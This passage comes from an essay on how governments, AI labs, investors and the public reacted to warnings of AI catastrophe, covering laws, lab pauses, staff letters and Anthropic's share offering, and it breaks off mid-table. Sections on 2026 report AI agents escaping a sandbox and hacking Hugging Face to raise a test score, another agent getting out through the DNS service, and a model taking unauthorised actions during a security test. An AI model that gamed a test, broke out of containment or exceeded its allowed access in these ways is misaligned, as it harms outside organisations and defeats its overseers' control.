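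However, neither institute could have stopped the release, and a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. There is some evidence that companies do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute, by then under its new name, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This reduced the risk of hacking rather than catastrophe, and the product was already on the market.

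Published safety frameworks are harder to credit to governments. Anthropic released one in September 2023, before any law required it, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. California has since made these frameworks a legal requirement, and a company that breaks its own can be fined. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise less, because the law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

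Incident reports could eventually provide the best evidence, but the public has seen little of it. California's emergency services office receives the reports confidentially, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Even then, a rise in reported incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers were reporting more honestly.

Governments now know more about frontier models than they did in 2022 and have a few legal powers over the companies that build them. Nobody has shown that this has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. In terms of Tan's model from the previous section, the laws barely change the labs' payoffs. A fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the reward for being first, and no regulator has set a common speed limit of the kind Gan modelled.

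### Did talk of extinction weaken regulation?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates how automated decisions affect people, thinks the warnings helped AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco bosses who met in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research, though he says the tobacco companies played down a harm and AI companies exaggerate a future one. He argues that in early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act threatened profits. In his view, talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. He concedes that executives probably didn't plan this together but noticed that the story worked.

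AlgorithmWatch had made a more philosophical version of the case the year before. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because doing so costs nothing in the near term. The company's profits are safe unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object that multiplying even a small chance of extinction by all future generations makes it outweigh any present injustice.

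Kayser-Bril's main evidence is von der Leyen's speech. He says that seconds after quoting the extinction statement she praised the "voluntary rules" of American companies, and that a few months later she pushed to water down the AI Act. But in the transcript, after the quotation, she first asks the Parliament to adopt the Act quickly, then proposes an international panel of experts, and only then mentions the voluntary rules. She wanted European companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily "before it comes into force", as a stopgap. The Commission did propose to delay and simplify parts of the Act, but that was in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated reason was the competitiveness of European business.

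Britain fits the criticism better. Sunak quoted the same statement but declined to legislate, and the institute he founded relied on the companies' consent. Biden also began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies had made by July 2023. If governments had done nothing more after that year, AlgorithmWatch would have a good case that extinction warnings led to promises and not to law.

But binding laws followed. The AI Act's tier for systemic risk, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all impose legal duties, and the text of each shows a clear concern with catastrophe. If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they instead produced a new kind. The organisation behind the most famous extinction warning also co-sponsored SB 1047, which the companies then fought. This would be hard to explain if the warnings were only a trick to avoid binding rules. It seems more likely that lab heads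 wanted governments to worry about the danger but didn't want this particular remedy, or any expensive one.

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is harder to test, because nobody knows which laws politicians would otherwise have passed. In California, at least, bills on present harms did much better than those on hypothetical ones. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 bills on generative AI, many of them about deepfakes and other harms that had already happened.

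The opposite has happened in Europe, where AlgorithmWatch has more reason to be unhappy. The rules for frontier models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and DLA Piper now calls August 2026 the "original" enforcement date for most of the Act. The rules that protect people from discrimination today are therefore taking effect after those that cover risks such as models copying themselves. Business lobbying is enough to explain the delay, since the high-risk rules affect far more companies, but these are still the priorities that AlgorithmWatch had complained about.

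## When have governments raced and labs held back?

The founders in this history mostly responded to warnings by building AI, and governments mostly with tests and laws. But some governments have raced, and some labs have held back, at least for a few weeks at a time. The best-known case of a government racing is older than AI research.

### The letter that asked for a bomb

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. German chemists had split the uranium atom the previous December, and Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. He asked Albert Einstein for help because a president would read a letter from Einstein. In a letter to Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling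 ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He recommended that the government stay in touch with the physicists, secure its own supply of ore and help speed up their experiments.

Roosevelt heard the warning in October and set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. Work went slowly for almost two years. Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort only after a group of British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Einstein's letter helped start the American bomb project, but the British report might have been enough without it.

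The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to be useful, and left its physicists with a small research programme. American investigators discovered this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned of it, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

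Much of this resembles the AI race. Roosevelt had a rival he knew little about and couldn't hold to an agreement, and he thought a bomb far safer in American hands than in German ones. The American programme also continued after the reason for starting it had gone. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the comparison in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

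But Einstein was asking for a faster nuclear programme, so Roosevelt was following his advice, whereas most people who warn about superintelligence want the opposite. The danger was also different, because a country can deter an enemy's bomb with its own but can't protect itself from an uncontrolled AI by building another.

The physicists did consider one danger that everybody would have shared. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't, and the work continued. AI researchers have no such calculation to fall back on. As Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, admits, they lack a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

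### Danger as a reason to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He took the danger of losing control seriously. He also thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that superintelligence would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He both expected and wanted the US government to eventually run the work itself.

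Aschenbrenner argued that safety depended on winning. If the United States and its allies were far enough ahead, they could spend some of their lead on making the technology safe, but in a close race they would have no time to spare. This is more careful than arguing only for getting there first, and Aschenbrenner accepts everything that those warning of catastrophe say about the danger. But his plan works only if the leader gives up part of the lead, and a leader alarmed by his essay's account of the Chinese threat may not want to. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the winner is more careful when its lead is bigger and less careful when there is more enmity between the competitors. Aschenbrenner's essay was likely to increase both the lead and the enmity.

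In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The timing suggests that Aschenbrenner had some influence, but this is weak evidence because people had been using the Manhattan Project comparison for years, including Altman in a 2015 email to Musk.

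President Trump left the race to private companies and tried to remove obstacles for them. In January 2025 he ordered officials to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety." In July the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

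The action plan addressed some of the warnings, but it didn't propose slowing AI development. It directed officials to test whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI, partly because the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems.

This is weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe make governments race. Trump calls the danger a hoax, so he can hardly be racing because he fears it. He seems to have accepted that superintelligence would be powerful but rejected the rest of the warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to Aschenbrenner's reasoning in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him saying that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters." But he was describing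 a danger from China, and there is no sign that he was thinking of an AI out of control.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing in the way Bessent assumed. They argue that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that an American sprint could provoke it into trying. If they are right, the United States is repeating the mistake of 1939, and this time it could create the competitor it fears. Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of Xi Jinping, China's leader. But leaders, including Xi, give up little by talking about safety in public.

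The same administration has also restrained AI companies, but what moved officials was a demonstration that AI could break into American computers, after they had ignored forecasts that it might kill everyone. In February 2026 several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic or went public with their fears, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that the subject hardly registered in the White House or Congress. Two months later, Anthropic's announcement about Mythos's hacking ability pushed the administration into what Axios called "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper." By August the leading labs faced a voluntary federal review process, the details of which were unpublished.

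### New names for the institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He assigned the centre to test models for national security risks, examine foreign models, and oppose regulation abroad that he considered burdensome.

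Governments only partly gave up on catastrophic risk, though many people took the new names as a sign that they had stopped caring about safety. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed on both lists, while the British institute dropped bias, which few people consider catastrophic. It also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on making AI do what people intend. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test the institute was running, one of two incidents that led Anthropic to pause some training.

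The American change went further, because the centre's new mission included helping American companies to win. Its examination of Chinese models serves both safety and competition, because a flaw in a Chinese model is a real risk to its users and also an argument for buying an American one.

### A letter from inside the labs

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. Thousands of its AI agents escaped, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get a higher score on the test. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

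One week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few smaller companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at the start and 1,224 a day later (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Dario Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anybody to do so immediately, though news reports have often called the letter a demand for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the full text, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. Asking for less was partly a way to collect signatures, as was leaving remedies out of the 2023 extinction statement. Nate Soares, the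 head of MIRI, complained that the letter's writers were "softpedaling" and that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could refer to anything from hacking to the end of humanity.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the hacks prompted the letter. The hacks probably explain many of the signatures, but not the letter's subject, AI that does AI research. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a mechanism for a coordinated pause when it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

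Most staff, whatever they believed, also didn't sign the letter, even though its request was mild and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. By one count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages understate the letter's weight inside the companies, because senior people were far more likely to sign.

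Asking Washington was a sensible response to the problem as the signatories described it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and only governments could relieve that pressure. But a company also risks little by supporting such a request if it expects the government to refuse. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on some safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he wanted such a policy and called the lack of one "the big issue."

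### What the labs stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company gave these reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of such training was still on hold at the time of publication.

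Some people credited the letter with the pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered on X whether they were a "success story" for it. The dates make it unlikely that the letter caused OpenAI's pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of that pause to late July, though people often place it in August, when the company announced it. By 30 July, two days after the letter appeared, Altman had already said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training.

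The halt was expensive but limited in scope. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. The company released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the halt. Five days later, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

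Anthropic's behaviour is harder to interpret. On 14 August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI's 18 August announcement as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious. But at the start of September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it reported in late July. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

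Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the pause affected only some training environments. But anyone at OpenAI who read the first statement would have concluded that Anthropic was training as normal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can persuade its rival to stop only if the rival finds out. The pause reduced Anthropic's own risks, but by keeping quiet about it, Anthropic gave up most of any effect it might have had on OpenAI.

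Pachocki published his warning on 6 September, between OpenAI's two halts. He wrote that internal results had given him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue until AI systems were improving themselves. He also wrote that OpenAI's main method of checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write down, was becoming less reliable. He thought no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards for labs, which governments or outside auditors could enforce.

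In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier." He added that he didn't mean that speeding up was right for the field as a whole. The two statements are consistent if the field is a race that no lab can stop alone. His best argument for going fast was that only very capable AI may be able to protect computer systems from other AI. That argument depends on the defender's AI being under control, and he said no lab could yet ensure this for much longer if development continued at full speed.

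Pachocki announced no new halt in his essay. On 12 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the president had responded, "whoever wins with AI wins." Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was too divided to act before a major incident.

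On 20 September another OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access got out. It found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up website addresses. OpenAI announced a second halt on 25 September and stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its defences. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted, with tighter security and no internet access. This halt seems to have been broader than the first and about twice as long.

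All these pauses followed something that had already gone wrong inside the company, not a forecast alone. They are some evidence against Tan's prediction that small disasters wouldn't slow a race, although a few weeks is not much of a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier," which no lab can provide by itself.

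### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to halt the development of its models if it couldn't control their risks. The company removed that promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic argued in the revised policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," Firstpost reported. Anthropic instead committed to using safeguards, publishing safety evaluations of its models, and regularly explaining how it was handling the risks.

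Kaplan makes the same argument Altman made to Musk in 2015, and both assume that rivals won't stop. But a public promise to halt under stated conditions is one of the few things that could make a rival willing to promise the same. Still, Anthropic's promise had been public for more than two years and OpenAI and Google had kept racing, so Anthropic had some reason to think it wasn't working.

Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* five months later. This was consistent with his objection to stopping alone, since the letter was about stopping together. His argument is harder to reconcile with that summer's events, when Anthropic paused some training on its own, without the promise, and its competitors did not obviously pull ahead. But the pause was partial and OpenAI was pausing too, so nobody knows how far one lab would fall behind if it halted alone for a long time.

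### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. He started at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He resigned on 8 September 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay, and attracted wide attention by accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives." CTV News reports that he thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine. He said his colleagues understood the stakes but felt they had to build superintelligence first, despite the danger, because they didn't trust anybody else to be responsible. Their reasoning, as he described it, is an example of Tan's saviour premium.

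Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), largely agreed with his colleague Coxon about the danger but, unlike Coxon, stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon asked other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to quit, in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

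The case for staying is strongest for people whose work makes models safer. Pachocki observed that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress on AI in general. Reading a model's written reasoning, for example, became possible only after labs had built models that reason in writing. Researchers who leave may lose access to the systems they most need to study, and the lab will keep building them with fewer people looking for faults. Employees also have influence that outsiders lack. *Pacing the Frontier* made news because the signatories were building the technology, and a letter from 1,200 former employees would have been easier to dismiss.

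But they have that influence because they might leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused. The head of its safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. If Freedman is right, some departures made it more valuable for the others to stay, at least for a while. The argument for staying is also much weaker for someone like Coxon. His job was to make models more capable, so his departure slowed Anthropic somewhat and took very little away from its safety work.

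### Rivals, power and losses

Knowing whether a reader is a lab or a regulator therefore does little to predict how it will react to a warning. It is more useful to ask whether the reader has a rival, whether it can constrain that rival, and whether it would bear the loss itself. The table applies these three questions to the clearest cases.

| Reader | Rival it couldn't bind | Who would bear the loss | Reaction |
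| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roosevelt, from 1939 | Germany | The side without a bomb | Raced, slowly at first |
| Trump administration, on slowing down | China | Everyone, if AI escaped control | Raced |
| Trump administration, on Mythos | None among the American labs | American companies and agencies | Reviewed new models |
| California, 2025 | None that it had to consider | Its residents, among others | Passed a law |
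| Anthropic, February 2026 | Other labs | Everyone | Dropped its pledge |
| OpenAI, July to October 2026 | Other labs | OpenAI and the organisations its agents hacked | Halted some training |

OpenAI's case shows why the third question matters. The company had as many rivals in August as in June, and no more power over them. But a lab whose agents break into another company faces lawsuits, angry officials and embarrassment before a stock market listing, while its competitors face much less of this. Extinction would hit OpenAI and Anthropic equally, so in Tan's model it doesn't affect the comparison between racing and waiting, whereas a hacking scandal does. This may be why an attack on Hugging Face stopped work that twenty years of warnings about extinction had not stopped.

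The Mythos case shows that a government is more willing to act on AI risks when it can bind the companies involved. The Trump administration says it can't slow down because of China, yet it was willing to review American models that threatened American computers. It had power over the companies that made them, and a review does little to slow the US in its race with China.

These three questions come from the same few cases they explain, so they need testing on others. The first also depends on the reader's judgment. A reader can be wrong about having a rival, as Roosevelt eventually was about Germany, and politicians in one country can disagree about whether a country such as China is a rival. In September 2026, while Bessent was saying that America couldn't pause, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States had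 a federal regulator.

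## How do investors, recruits and the public respond to warnings from AI companies?

When an AI lab gives the warning, many listeners suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, as The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reported in June 2026. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Early that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced preliminary filings for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. At about the same time, both raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown across the industry. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said this talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm public anger about AI.

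*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes the charge most broadly, saying that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its signatories disagree about the danger. They include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who both think superintelligence could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. So people can accuse a lab of using safety as marketing without thinking it made up the danger.

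### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Katja Grace's chronology shows that worry about AI catastrophe is older than the AI companies. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, Grace led a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Canadian MPs that it was "demonstrably false" to call the worry a "corporate PR stunt", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

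Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall telling Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also argue that whether talk of danger is profitable is slight evidence about how far to trust the executives and almost no evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how an investor or a regulator should react to the executives.

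Another reply is that if fear reliably sold AI, the biggest sellers would presumably use it, yet most large technology companies play the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of these models, compared AI to a microwave oven. The leaders of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, don't discuss extreme risks at all, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025).

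This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against marketing by particular companies. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody and gains little from a reputation for caution. Anthropic markets itself as the responsible lab, so warning customers about the danger also reminds them why they might prefer Anthropic.

The timing of the warnings doesn't settle the matter either. Amodei published a long and mostly hopeful essay about AI in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for money, which is odd behaviour for someone who raises money with fear. But in June 2026 the warnings got sharper just as the two labs prepared to sell shares. (They had also just reported how much of their own research AI was doing, so there was more to warn about.)

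In July 2026 a group of companies led by Huang urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Google and OpenAI signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. People accused it of lobbying to hold back the Chinese labs that give such models away. Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to The State of AI. Restrictions would certainly help Anthropic's business, but someone who believed that nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it would also want them, so the episode doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

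The lab heads are less willing to sign a warning that proposes a remedy that would stop their work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed it by the time of the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), but none of the three companies' leaders had.

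### A sincere warning can still advertise

A warning can increase an AI company's sales whatever the motive behind it. If Anthropic announces that its model can break into most computer systems, a bank that believes it has a reason to buy AI for its own defence. Analysts made this argument in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), a September article on how investors were taking the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. They said that if the threat is large enough, companies and governments have to spend money on AI. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

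But frightening people is a risky way to advertise. The Financial Times counted about five words concerning risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. That year the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's warnings. If Anthropic had cared only about sales, it would probably have worded its warnings more carefully.

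### Investors

No published study seems to link warnings of extinction to funding or share prices. In the closest study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by subject and tested whether shares that move with news on a given subject earn unusual returns, as they should if investors want compensation for bearing that risk. Only one of four subjects showed this effect. It is labelled misinformation, but its coverage peaked when governments made AI policy, such as when the EU passed the AI Act. The shares most exposed to this subject earned about 0.5% a month more than the least exposed, after standard adjustments.

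The category that would include an AI escaping control received no weight in the sorting, so Shen never tested it. The finding about policy still suggests that if warnings affect share prices, they may do so mainly through the laws they prompt.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. In the standard theory, people who think extinction has become more likely save less, because they may not live to spend the money, and this raises interest rates. But long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On that theory, the releases didn't make bond investors more afraid of extinction. However, the study looked at model releases rather than warnings, and Andrews and Farboodi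 list several other explanations for the fall in yields.

In theory, too, warnings of job loss and warnings of extinction might move AI share prices in different directions. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), people buy AI shares partly as insurance, because the shares would rise if AI took their livelihoods. Fear of losing one's job to AI therefore raises share prices. Extinction risk partly offsets this increase, because the futures in which AI shares pay the most are also those in which AI is most likely to kill the shareholders.

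The analysts who spoke to Axios mostly thought extinction was for others to worry about. Asked whether he cared about the AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said, "No." Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about an operational or security failure that would cost a company money. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinions varied widely, and that some people feared talk of catastrophe would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their own stakes. These are only a few interviews, but they are consistent with events at OpenAI that summer, when a hacking scandal had effects that forecasts of extinction had not.

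### The statement and the share offering

The Center for AI Safety released the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, and investors had asked for six to seven times as many shares as were on offer (Lim, 2026, *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*). The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Strong demand alone does not show that investors ignored the statement.

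The dates don't support that conclusion, because investors placed their orders before the statement came out. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) reported on 16 November that orders were already near seven times supply. The books were due to close at 4 p.m. on 17 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders* (2026).

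Investors could have changed their minds afterwards, but the total value of orders would hardly have shown it. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* that orders in a share offering are not binding, and that investors who expect to get only a fraction of what they ask for tend to order more than they want. On paper, half of those orders could have disappeared and demand would still have been about three times the number of shares Anthropic had to sell.

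The share price is better evidence, but Anthropic had no official price before 19 November. A crude substitute is the betting on the company's value on Liquid, a trading platform. Bettors there valued Anthropic at about $1.7 trillion on 17 November, and it ended its first day of official trading at about $1.76 trillion. This is some evidence against a large effect. But *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, and nobody can say how much of that fall, if any, was due to the statement.

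Even an unchanged price could hide an effect, because the statement might have pushed investors in both directions. Its signatories described Anthropic as racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else. That is a reason to sell for an investor who fears such a machine, and a reason to buy for one who wants a share of the profits. Anthropic's own prospectus had already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan also reported, so investors had heard about the danger from the company itself. (A prospectus is a poor example of marketing, since companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.)

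### Recruits

Warnings have probably helped Anthropic's recruitment more than its share price. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. Anthropic would have had far fewer such people to hire without decades of warnings.

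It is less clear what they did after joining, and individual cases differ. Hubinger does alignment research, while Coxon worked on making models more capable. The most important case is Amodei, who had good safety credentials and may have done as much as anyone to speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that before he joined OpenAI, they advised him against his push to build ever larger models, and that this push led to today's language models.

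Safety work and other work overlap. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do something dangerous and easier to sell.

The staff letter of July 2026 gives a rough idea of where worried employees work. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists the letter's first 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic supplied nearly half, although Google is a much larger company. This is consistent with the idea that a lab that talks about danger attracts people who fear it. But some signatories may have become worried only after they joined, and it is easier to sign a letter when the chief executive has signed it too.

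Anthropic may now be losing some of this advantage. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic was trying to create a "race to the top on safety." If Adler's acquaintances are typical, Anthropic will find it harder to hire safety researchers. That would probably hurt its safety work more than its progress, because a company with more than 5,000 employees can find plenty of engineers who don't worry about extinction.

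### The public

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact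 would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The p-values account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
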